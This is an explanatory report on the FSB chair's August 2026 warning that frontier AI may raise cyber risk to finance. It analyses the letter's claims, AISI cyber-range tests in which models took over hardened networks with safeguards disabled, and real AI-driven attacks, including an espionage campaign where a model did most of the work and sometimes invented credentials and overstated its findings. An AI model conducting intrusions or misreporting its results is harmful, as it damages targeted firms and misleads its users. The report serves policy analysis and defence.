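# The FSB chair's August 2026 warning on frontier AI and cyberattacks on finance

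## The Financial Stability Board and the background to its letter

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of the central banks, finance ministries and regulators that oversee the world's financial system. On 31 August 2026 the FSB (2026) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, for their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The letter covers some of the FSB's usual concerns, such as borrowing by investors and high share prices. It also covers a newer concern, cyber risk, which is the chance and size of loss from computer systems being attacked or failing. Bailey wrote that the most capable AI models could increase that risk, and asked banks and governments to prepare.

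Neither Bailey nor the FSB can order anyone to act on the warning. The warning's influence depends on who belongs to the FSB and what those members do in their own jurisdictions.

### What the FSB is

G20 leaders created the FSB in April 2009, during the global financial crisis, from an older body, the Financial Stability Forum. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) sets out its tasks. Members look for weaknesses in the global financial system and work out what regulators should do about them. They also share information, support planning for cross-border crises, and check whether countries have done what they agreed to do.

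The Plenary, the assembly of all members, makes the FSB's decisions. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, it has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions (24 countries and territories, plus the European Union). Another 14 come from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and from the committees that write international rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. The large economies send several people each. The United States, for example, sends officials from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Russia are also members, though the FSB notes in its list of members that the Russian authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now. About 70 other jurisdictions have contact with the FSB only through regional groups. Banks, cloud companies and AI developers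 have no seats, but the chair can invite people from the private sector to particular sessions.

The Plenary decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. The FSB's work programme states that its activities and decisions "shall not be binding" (FSB, 2026). The FSB has a secretariat of about 40 people in Basel, most of them on loan from member authorities. It has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Its members commit to implementing international financial standards and to letting other members review their progress, and the FSB reports on the results. A bank in Toronto or Frankfurt follows its own supervisor's instructions, so an FSB recommendation reaches that bank only if the national authority adopts it.

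Authorities often carry out agreed reforms late or only in part. In an October 2025 letter to the same G20 ministers and governors, Bailey reported that countries had still not fully implemented Basel III, the bank capital and liquidity standards drawn up after the crisis (FSB, 2025). He also reported that a G20 plan to make cross-border payments cheaper and faster would miss its 2027 timetable. Both were long-standing commitments set out in detailed texts, so a request about frontier AI made in a letter starts from a weaker position.

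Bailey holds two posts with very different powers. Since March 2020 he has been Governor of the Bank of England, which supervises British banks and can make rules for them. He has chaired the FSB since 1 July 2025, for a three-year term that the Plenary can renew once. His career has been largely in supervision, according to the FSB's (2025) announcement of his nomination. He ran Britain's Financial Conduct Authority from 2016 to 2020, and before that the arm of the Bank of England that oversees banks and insurers. Earlier still, he headed the Bank's unit for dealing with failing banks.

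Under the Charter, the chair's duty in that role is entirely to the FSB and its members, and a deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, holds the Bank of England's own seat. The chair is the FSB's main spokesperson and acts within directions from the Plenary, which adopts reports, standards and recommendations. A chair's letter carries less formal weight than any of these. Only the chair signs it, and Bailey writes his in the first person. A chair can therefore raise a subject with ministers without waiting for 25 jurisdictions to agree on a text.

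### The terms, in the case of one bank

Most of the terms used in the debate can be explained with the example of a medium-sized bank whose customers pay their bills through a website and a phone app. When a customer's phone connects, it checks a certificate, a digital identity document showing that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The bank's programmers took the code for this check from a free software library that thousands of other organisations also use.

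Suppose the library contains a mistake that makes it accept certain forged certificates as genuine. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. (The FSB also uses the word more broadly, for any weakness in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing by investment funds.) A vulnerability can go unnoticed in a program for decades and do no harm. It becomes dangerous once somebody has an *exploit*, a working method of using it to break in or cause harm. Here the exploit would be a way of producing forged certificates that pass the check. A criminal could then put up a copy of the bank's website that customers' phones would accept as genuine, and collect their passwords.

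A *patch* is the software change that removes the vulnerability. The volunteers or companies who maintain the library have to write it, and the bank then has to test and deploy it. Testing is needed because a bad change to this code could lock out genuine customers. Customers may also have to update their phones. Attackers can still exploit the flaw wherever the old code is running.

This example is close to a real case. In a May update on its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to visitors. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

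Mythos Preview was at that time a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at attacking software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, other developers who build better programming assistants should expect them to have similar abilities, whether or not they intend it.

The bank also depends on systems it does not own. When a customer pays a landlord who banks elsewhere, the money travels through *financial market infrastructure*, the shared systems that carry out payments, clearing (working out who owes what to whom) and settlement (the final transfer). If those systems stop, the bank may have no other way to make the payment. The bank and many of its competitors also run their apps on computers rented from the same cloud company. That makes the cloud company a *critical third party*,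 an outside supplier whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) gives authorities four questions to ask about such suppliers: how much firms need the service, how few companies provide it, how easily a customer could switch, and how quickly the service could recover. The report also covers suppliers further back in the chain, such as chip manufacturers, which a bank may depend on through its cloud company without ever dealing with them directly. If a bank finds a serious bug in a free software library, it has little recourse against the people who wrote it.

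*Financial stability* is the financial system's ability to keep providing payments, credit and markets through a shock. If criminals exploit a flaw to steal the passwords of a few hundred customers, they harm the bank and those customers but do not affect financial stability. Stability is at risk if the same flaw lets an attacker shut down the payment system or a cloud company, leaving dozens of banks unable to make payments on the same day. In a November 2025 letter, Bailey called the supply of credit to economies "a critical test of financial stability" (FSB, 2025). By that standard, a cyberattack that causes small direct losses can matter more to the FSB than a very expensive one if it disrupts the supply of credit.

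### The FSB on AI before April 2026

Until the spring of 2026 the FSB treated AI mainly as something that banks were adopting. It studied the subject in 2017 and again in 2024, when it listed four areas in which AI could make existing weaknesses worse: dependence on a small number of suppliers, trading programs that all move the same way, cyber risk, and poor models or data. In 2024 it also noted that AI could help people commit fraud and spread false information in markets, but it focused mostly on what could go wrong inside firms that used the technology.

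Bailey kept to this approach in his October 2025 letter. He wrote that AI adoption was bringing innovation and efficiency while amplifying "third-party dependencies, cyber risks and model governance challenges". He raised this near the end of the letter, after discussing cross-border payments, crypto-assets and the slow progress of agreed reforms.

The monitoring report that went to the G20 with that letter shows how limited the authorities' data were at the time. The FSB had surveyed its members early in 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on how firms used AI, but they defined AI differently. To monitor cyber risk, authorities usually collected general reports of cyber incidents and tried to identify those that involved AI. Several also asked firms about AI-related cyber weaknesses. Incident reports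 describe attacks that have already happened to firms that report them, so they could hardly have given early warning of a sudden improvement in attackers' capabilities.

The November letter to G20 heads of government did not mention AI. The FSB's 2026 work programme, published in February, included plans for a set of sound practices for financial firms adopting AI, and separate work on how governments and companies could prepare together for major operational disruptions.

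### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In many cases the model had also produced exploits without human guidance. Because of these capabilities, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses before it offered models of this class to the public.

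In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected defenders access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

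This problem differed from the one financial authorities had covered in their reports. A bank that had never adopted AI would be as exposed as other banks, because the danger lay in what outsiders could do to its software. The arrangement was also meant to be temporary. Anthropic expected comparable abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less careful about release. While the arrangement lasted, a private American company chose who could use the best available tool to look for flaws. All the named launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, while most FSB members are responsible for banks elsewhere.

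In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in total. By then, checking and patching the flaws was slower than finding them.

### From the April letter to the eve of the August one

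Bailey's next letter to the G20 ministers, dated 13 April (FSB, 2026), came six days after the Mythos announcement but contained nothing about it. It was about the conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices and government bond yields. Bailey feared that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time, which he called a "double or triple 'whammy'". He named high asset prices, private credit (loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks), and funds that had borrowed heavily to trade government bonds. He mentioned AI only as an industry with stretched valuations and a need for very large investment.

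The omission does not mean much, because two days later Bailey spoke about Mythos at Columbia University in New York. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, he named Mythos and the escalation in the Gulf as the two events that had moved cyber risk up the regulators' rankings. In May, KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, which draws on the Financial Times, described a plan for Anthropic to brief finance ministries and central banks from the FSB, at Bailey's request, on what the model could do.

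The Plenary met in London on 1 June. In its summary of the meeting, the FSB (2026) said that two new developments, the Middle East conflict and the arrival of powerful frontier models, had complicated the outlook. Members thought that such models "may sharply increase cyber risks". They added that patching was important but "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". In the example above, a bank that hurries an untested patch into its certificate checks could shut out its own customers even without an attack.

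The next day, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare and communications better represented than before. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

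On 10 June the FSB put its twelve sound practices, which the US presidency of the G20 had requested, out for comment. The last two dealt with cyber, technology and supplier risks connected with AI. The FSB (2026) stated that the practices were not an international standard and that its members had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help. The work had begun when the question was how a bank should use AI responsibly, and the final version was not due until October. As the G20 ministers prepared to travel to Asheville, the Plenary's published view of models like Mythos was still little more than two sentences in the summary of its June meeting.

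## What the letter claims, and how strongly

Bailey's two-page letter is dated Friday 28 August, and the FSB published it the following Monday, when the ministers' meeting opened. He begins with the economy and the markets, covering the conflict in the Middle East, inflation, government debt, private credit and high asset prices. He then turns to investors who borrow to buy shares. Frontier AI comes after both topics, according to the summary in *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow.

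### The argument in five steps

Bailey does not number his points, but his argument about AI has roughly five steps.

1. Frontier models are becoming more capable. Fitzgerald, in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes Bailey on their "increasingly sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving abilities, as well as threat capabilities".
2. Such models "may have the ability materially to alter" three features of cyber risk: its speed, its scale and its economics.
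3. The financial system could spread the damage. Many firms depend on a few technology suppliers, and disruption can cross borders through those suppliers, through shared infrastructure and through international business.
4. Attacks could therefore undermine confidence across whole markets, well beyond the firms that attackers hit.
5. Many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models, which adds to the risk "for the financial sector and beyond".

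Bailey states as fact that models are gaining abilities, that finance relies on concentrated suppliers and that many jurisdictions lack protocols. He is more tentative about whether AI will lead to harm, writing that models "may" have the ability to change cyber risk and that the change "could" undermine confidence. He hedges twice with "may have the ability", because he is not certain that models have the ability, and even if they do, it might not be used.

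The verb "alter" is also cautious, since a change in cyber risk is not necessarily an increase. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Bailey also writes that frontier AI offers "significant opportunities" for defence. But he plainly expects trouble. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". The FSB's members had been blunter in June, when they warned of a possible sharp increase.

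The claim about shared suppliers does not depend on AI. The FSB was worried about them before Mythos appeared, and an ordinary attack or a botched update at a large cloud company would spread through finance in the same way. AI matters only if it makes such a failure more likely or harder to recover from. A wide failure would also not necessarily destroy confidence. Customers who cannot pay by phone for an afternoon are annoyed, but few conclude that their money has gone. Bailey links disruption to lost confidence without explaining how one leads to the other.

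He is more specific about cross-border risks, writing that differences between countries in law, cyber skills and recovery "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy*). Even a bank with excellent defences could have its payments held up because an institution abroad cannot rebuild its systems.

The missing protocols are part of a separate argument for Bailey's request to governments. That argument also depends on the premise that protocols would work. A country with excellent rules for releasing models could still suffer an attack by somebody using a model released elsewhere. Bailey seems to have this in mind, because he writes that the risks "will not respect national borders" and asks for action "on a global basis".

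### Missing figures, names and dates

In the passages that the FSB, the press and law firms have reproduced, Bailey does not count vulnerabilities, estimate losses or give a probability of a serious attack. He sets no deadline for firms or governments. He names no model, developer or incident, and he does not name or count the "many jurisdictions" that lack protocols. He also does not say whether "immediate" means weeks or a couple of years.

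Bailey refers to "recent developments" twice, once as having shown him that protocols were missing and once as the reason preparation must keep up with capability. He does not say which developments he means. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, notes that the background included recent safety tests in which advanced models acted against outside organisations. The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026) states that the letter cited one such case. Fitzgerald reports that Bailey did not address it directly, which is probably right, since none of the published quotations mentions it.

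Some of this vagueness is normal, because a two-page letter to ministers has no room for an evidence review, and a public list of weak points in banking would help attackers. But the vagueness makes the warning hard to test. Even if 2027 passes without a major AI-driven attack on a bank, that won't show Bailey was wrong, because he wrote only about what AI may be able to do.

Recent events support the letter's warning about markets better than its warning about AI. Richter (2026), in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*, quotes Bailey's remark that borrowing can deepen a fall in markets, "as recent weeks have demonstrated". In the published passages, Bailey cites no comparable loss from an AI-driven attack.

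### What Bailey asks for

The most detailed requests are for financial firms, technology companies and the operators of market infrastructure. They "will therefore need to" get better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and at responding to attacks and recovering from them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). They should prepare for many firms failing at the same time, or for the failure of a technology that many firms share. They should also be able to do *bare-metal recovery*, which means rebuilding systems and data from empty machines without trusting anything that was running before the attack. Bailey adds that the critical third parties finance depends on must also be resilient.

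He also cautions that if firms have to patch faster than they can test, the patches may themselves cause failures. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* is among the few reports to include this point, which the FSB's members had already made in June.

Bailey wants authorities to prepare for the same conditions. He also wants them to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models, which "should in my view be a priority". Such steps might include a *release protocol*, a set procedure for deciding whether, when and to whom a developer makes an advanced model available. Bailey does not say what the procedure should contain or which part of a government should run it. He was writing to finance ministers and central bankers, who in most countries do not decide which AI models go on sale.

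The FSB commits to very little. It is "looking at what steps it can take, within its mandate and expertise", according to its press release. Martin adds that it is examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. Neither statement gives a date or commits the FSB to publishing a particular document.

A reader who doubts that AI will change cyber risk much could still agree with nearly everything Bailey asks of firms. A bank that can rebuild its systems from empty machines is safer against a criminal gang that doesn't use AI, and against its own bad updates. But the request about releasing models makes sense only if the models are dangerous enough to justify controlling them, so it depends much more on the tentative parts of the argument.

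### Two readings of "most immediate concern"

In the sentence that drew the most attention, Bailey writes that "the most immediate concern" for the financial system is the potential effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. He may be ranking only the effects of frontier AI, in which case he expects cyberattacks to cause trouble in finance before the others do. He may instead be ranking every danger to financial stability, which would put AI-driven cyber risk above government debt, private credit and borrowing by investors.

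A finance ministry that accepted the broad reading would have reason to move staff and attention from debt markets to cyber defence. One that accepted the narrow reading would not, because Bailey would be adding a danger without ranking the others lower.

There is some support for the broad reading. "For the financial system" sounds like a claim about the system as a whole. The FSB (2026) encouraged that reading on its website, where a one-line introduction calls the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern to the financial system" and mentions nothing else. The headline above it is also only about AI. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that the focus on AI was a departure from Bailey's previous two letters. In the spring, according to City AM's *Bank of England*, Bailey had suggested that Mythos was as large a threat to the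 global economy as the war in Iran. However, that comparison is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it treats the two threats as equal.

The context favours the narrow reading. In the press release, the sentence about the most immediate concern directly follows one about the emergence of frontier models and their abilities. It is most naturally read as telling finance ministers which consequence of those abilities to worry about first, ahead of the other AI dangers on the FSB's 2024 list, such as trading programs that all move together. Even on this reading, Bailey has said something new by putting cyber risk first, because in 2024 it was just one of the four items listed.

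The words "for the financial system" also fit this reading. Bailey writes that safer releases would benefit "all sectors of the economy", so he is thinking of dangers well beyond banks. The phrase refers to the part of the problem that concerns his readers.

Bailey's treatment of the other dangers is also evidence that he did not rank AI first. On the page that carries the letter, the FSB (2026) describes a disorderly fall in markets first and then says that frontier models have "further complicated" the picture. The press release has roughly eighty words on markets and ninety on frontier AI. In the letter, Bailey lists weaknesses in government debt, including heavy issuance, shorter maturities and leverage (borrowing to invest). In private credit, he lists ties to banks, opacity, and funds whose investors can ask for their money faster than the funds can sell their loans. He also describes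 exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money, and hedge funds that could carry losses from shares into government bonds. Richter, a market commentator who quotes this half of the letter at length, concluded that "everything was on top of the list", although he thought AI got special treatment.

"Immediate" also refers to timing, and a danger can be close without being the largest. Bailey does not compare the possible losses from a cyberattack with those from a market crash.

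The FSB's next communication also supports the narrow reading, which is very probably right. On 12 October the FSB announced another letter from Bailey to the G20 ministers. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which lists volatile government bond markets, then private credit, then risks related to AI. It does not mention cyber risk by name. Bailey could have changed his mind in six weeks, and a press notice is only a summary, but one would expect the FSB to give the greatest danger on its list more prominence.

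The two halves of the letter are still connected. Bailey worries that "a large shock or combination of shocks" could set off several market weaknesses at once, and a serious cyberattack could be one of those shocks. Both halves also involve the largest cloud companies. Banks run on their computers, and Bailey is concerned about how heavily the cloud and AI companies have invested in one another. An attack that took one of these cloud companies offline could therefore interrupt payments and lower share prices on the same day. Bailey does not draw this connection himself in the published passages.

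### How the press reported it

Most outlets took the broad reading, and several made the claim stronger than Bailey had. Reuters reported that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system, which is close to what Bailey wrote. The Express Tribune ran the Reuters story under the headline *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), which replaced "most immediate" with "top" and so changed a claim about timing into one about importance. Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* called the models themselves "the most urgent threat" to the system. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Bailey had placed cyber risk "above every other item" on the FSB's list.

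Other reports stated the letter's claims more strongly than Bailey did. In *FSB chair*, Knab (2026) wrote that Bailey had warned that AI had already begun to change cyber risk, where Bailey wrote "may", and that "most" jurisdictions had no rules for releasing such models, where he wrote "many". ABA Banking Journal changed "materially" to "drastically". In financial regulation, a material change is one large enough to affect somebody's decision, which can be much smaller than a drastic change. Central Banking's headline refers to AI crashing the global financial system, whereas Bailey wrote that it could undermine confidence.

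PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interpreted the letter as a call to move safety controls "further upstream", so that developers would have to test and secure a powerful model adequately before releasing it. That is a reasonable guess at what "appropriate steps" might involve, but Bailey's published words do not include this requirement.

Some coverage was careful. The headline of Roland (2026), *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, does not rank the risk, and Wealth Professional kept the phrase "may have the ability". The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), describes frontier AI as an "emerging" risk to financial stability, mainly because of its potential effect on cyber resilience.

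Many headlines also attributed the warning to the FSB, or to "the watchdog". The FSB's press release more precisely attributes the main warnings and requests to "Mr Bailey". The distinction matters little for the general claim about cyber risk, since the FSB's members had agreed on something similar in June. It matters more for the request about releasing models, where Bailey writes that recent developments had "highlighted to me" the lack of protocols and presents the priority as his own view.

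## How AI changes the scale of attacks

Scale, the number of attacks that can run at once, is one of the three features of cyber risk that Bailey thinks frontier models may change. It differs from severity, which is the harm a single attack does. A group that spends a year planning one break-in and then shuts down a country's payment system has carried out one very severe attack, while a gang that breaks into a thousand small firms in a week and steals a few customer records from each has carried out many attacks of low severity.

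Several official bodies expect AI to change the scale of attacks more than their nature. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that new types of attack matter less to financial stability than the scale effects of AI across technologies that many firms share. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in early November of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Horne expects this rise because attackers can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses in far greater numbers, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

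### Why autonomy matters

In an intrusion, attackers choose and study a target, get into its network, gain wider permissions, and move from machine to machine towards whatever they want. Then they steal data, move money or cause damage. If skilled people have to do all of this themselves, their hours limit how many intrusions they can carry out.

A criminal group with ten specialists who each work 40 hours a week can manage 20 intrusions a week if each intrusion takes 20 hours of skilled work. If a model does 80% of the work, each intrusion needs only four human hours, and the group can manage 100 a week. At 90% the limit rises to 200, and at 99% to 2,000. In general, the weekly limit is *H* / (*h*(1 − *s*)), where *H* is the number of human hours available each week, *h* is the hours of work per intrusion, and *s* is the share done by the model.

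The last few percent of automation therefore matter a great deal. Raising the model's share of the work from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of possible attacks by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90%. Once the model needs no help, the number of attacks is limited by computing power and the money to pay for it, rather than by specialists' hours. A model that gets stuck at one step in every attack and needs an expert to complete it is much less useful to a criminal than one that finishes.

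The calculation leaves out the work that follows a break-in. Someone still has to launder the stolen money or negotiate a ransom, and a gang that can break into 2,000 firms in a week may not be able to blackmail them all that quickly. So break-ins could grow much faster than losses.

OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses autonomy to define its highest level of cyber danger. Under its safety framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find and build working exploits for many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Before it released the first of its Astra models, it said it could not rule out "Critical".

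### The AI Security Institute's tests

The best public evidence on how much of an attack a model can complete alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called *cyber ranges*, to test attacking skills. It gives a model a goal and some starting access, then records how far the model gets.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small company network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for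 the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI had also been testing models on shorter puzzles that each require one skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. But a model can be good at every separate skill and still fail to carry out a long attack, so the range result is more relevant to scale.

AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher cap. An attacker could therefore improve the odds of success by buying more computing time, without hiring anyone.

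Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which solved both ranges. AISI noted that its estimates can change considerably between versions of a model, even when the developer releases nothing under a new name.

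These two ranges were easy in some important ways. AISI had planted a route for the model to find, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and that it would build harder ranges to find out.

The hardest so far is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered areas for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts. Software on the machines automatically blocked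 suspicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy range has no intentionally planted route to compromise. The models therefore had no guarantee that a solution existed, whereas on a range with a planted route, a model can keep trying until it finds the one the designers had in mind. The models formed theories about the hardened services, ran experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

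| AISI's results in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
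| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that the model is reliable on the one network tested, since a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have such a streak less than once in twenty tries. The runs don't measure its success rate on other networks.

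GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker running a fixed number of copies would make nearly three times as many attempts in the same time with the newer model. The newer model's median run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt on a much easier network.

### The conditions of the December test

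AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for its tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. A criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get around them. How long this protection lasts depends on whether other developers release comparable models without safeguards, which Anthropic warned in June could happen.

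No human or AI security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of forgotten equipment may have made it harder, because such equipment usually helps the attacker.

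The most awkward condition was that AISI had set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The test therefore shows that the models can take control of a hardened network once they can reach its internal machines, but not that they can get through a hardened outer layer. Real networks also contain set-up errors, and attackers look for them, so the mistake makes the test less clean but not unrealistic.

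On the ranges, models have completed the middle stages of an intrusion on their own. They explored the network, gained permissions and moved between machines until they controlled the network. AISI chose the target and supplied the first foothold. Zero Energy ended when the model had administrative control, so it did not test whether the model could go on to disrupt a business or steal money. The NCSC still thought the result important enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day.

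### What attackers have done

The first widely reported attack in which an AI model did most of the work took place in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

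By the formula above, that share would let a team attack five to ten times as many targets, if the remaining work took a proportionate share of the hours. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations. Claude sometimes made up login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Such errors limit the scale of attacks because a person has to check the model's output, which takes up some of the hours the model saved.

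In 2026 attackers began to use tools that anyone could download. The best known is ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to carry out penetration tests, which are break-ins that an organisation permits to find its own weaknesses. In an alert on 13 November, reprinted in Great Bend Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August to automate several stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing data. According to the FBI, people with very little technical skill can use it to run complex operations against many targets at once.

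The alert gives two kinds of evidence for this claim about scale. Attackers who compromised customers of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. Neither figure measures successful attacks, since an attempted sign-in may fail and some of the people running ARTEX may be testing their own networks. The panels do show that the tool is hard to withdraw. Its developer took down the original code in October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition were still in circulation.

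On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks involving ARTEX and similar programs. The NCSC named five other such programs. Attackers ran them on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on models they paid illegal resellers to access. The programs searched exhaustively, adjusted immediately after failures and cost little to run in large numbers. However, they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker didn't already have.

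Three weeks earlier, officials had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the NCSC's statement, because the attacks it described relied on familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, and could multiply without anyone exploiting the new flaws. Existing attackers may also have been switching to AI tools while the total number of attacks stayed about the same, so the NCSC's statement does not show that the scale of attacks has grown.

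A few cases involve financial firms. The FBI's alert describes ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which financially motivated attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. CERT-In, India's national cyber response agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). These attacks hurt the firms and their customers, but stolen records and fraudulent payments are far smaller harms than the market-wide loss of confidence that Bailey describes.

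Other incidents in the same weeks are weaker evidence. Several large American banks had technical problems on 16 November, a few days after the FBI's alert, and some people suspected a connection. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to these problems or to the other outages that week. PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reports that in early December US officials said China-affiliated hackers were most likely behind break-ins at the CIA and the FBI, and its headline adds that the hackers used AI. Those attacks may have been very serious, but two break-ins are too few to show much about the scale of attacks.

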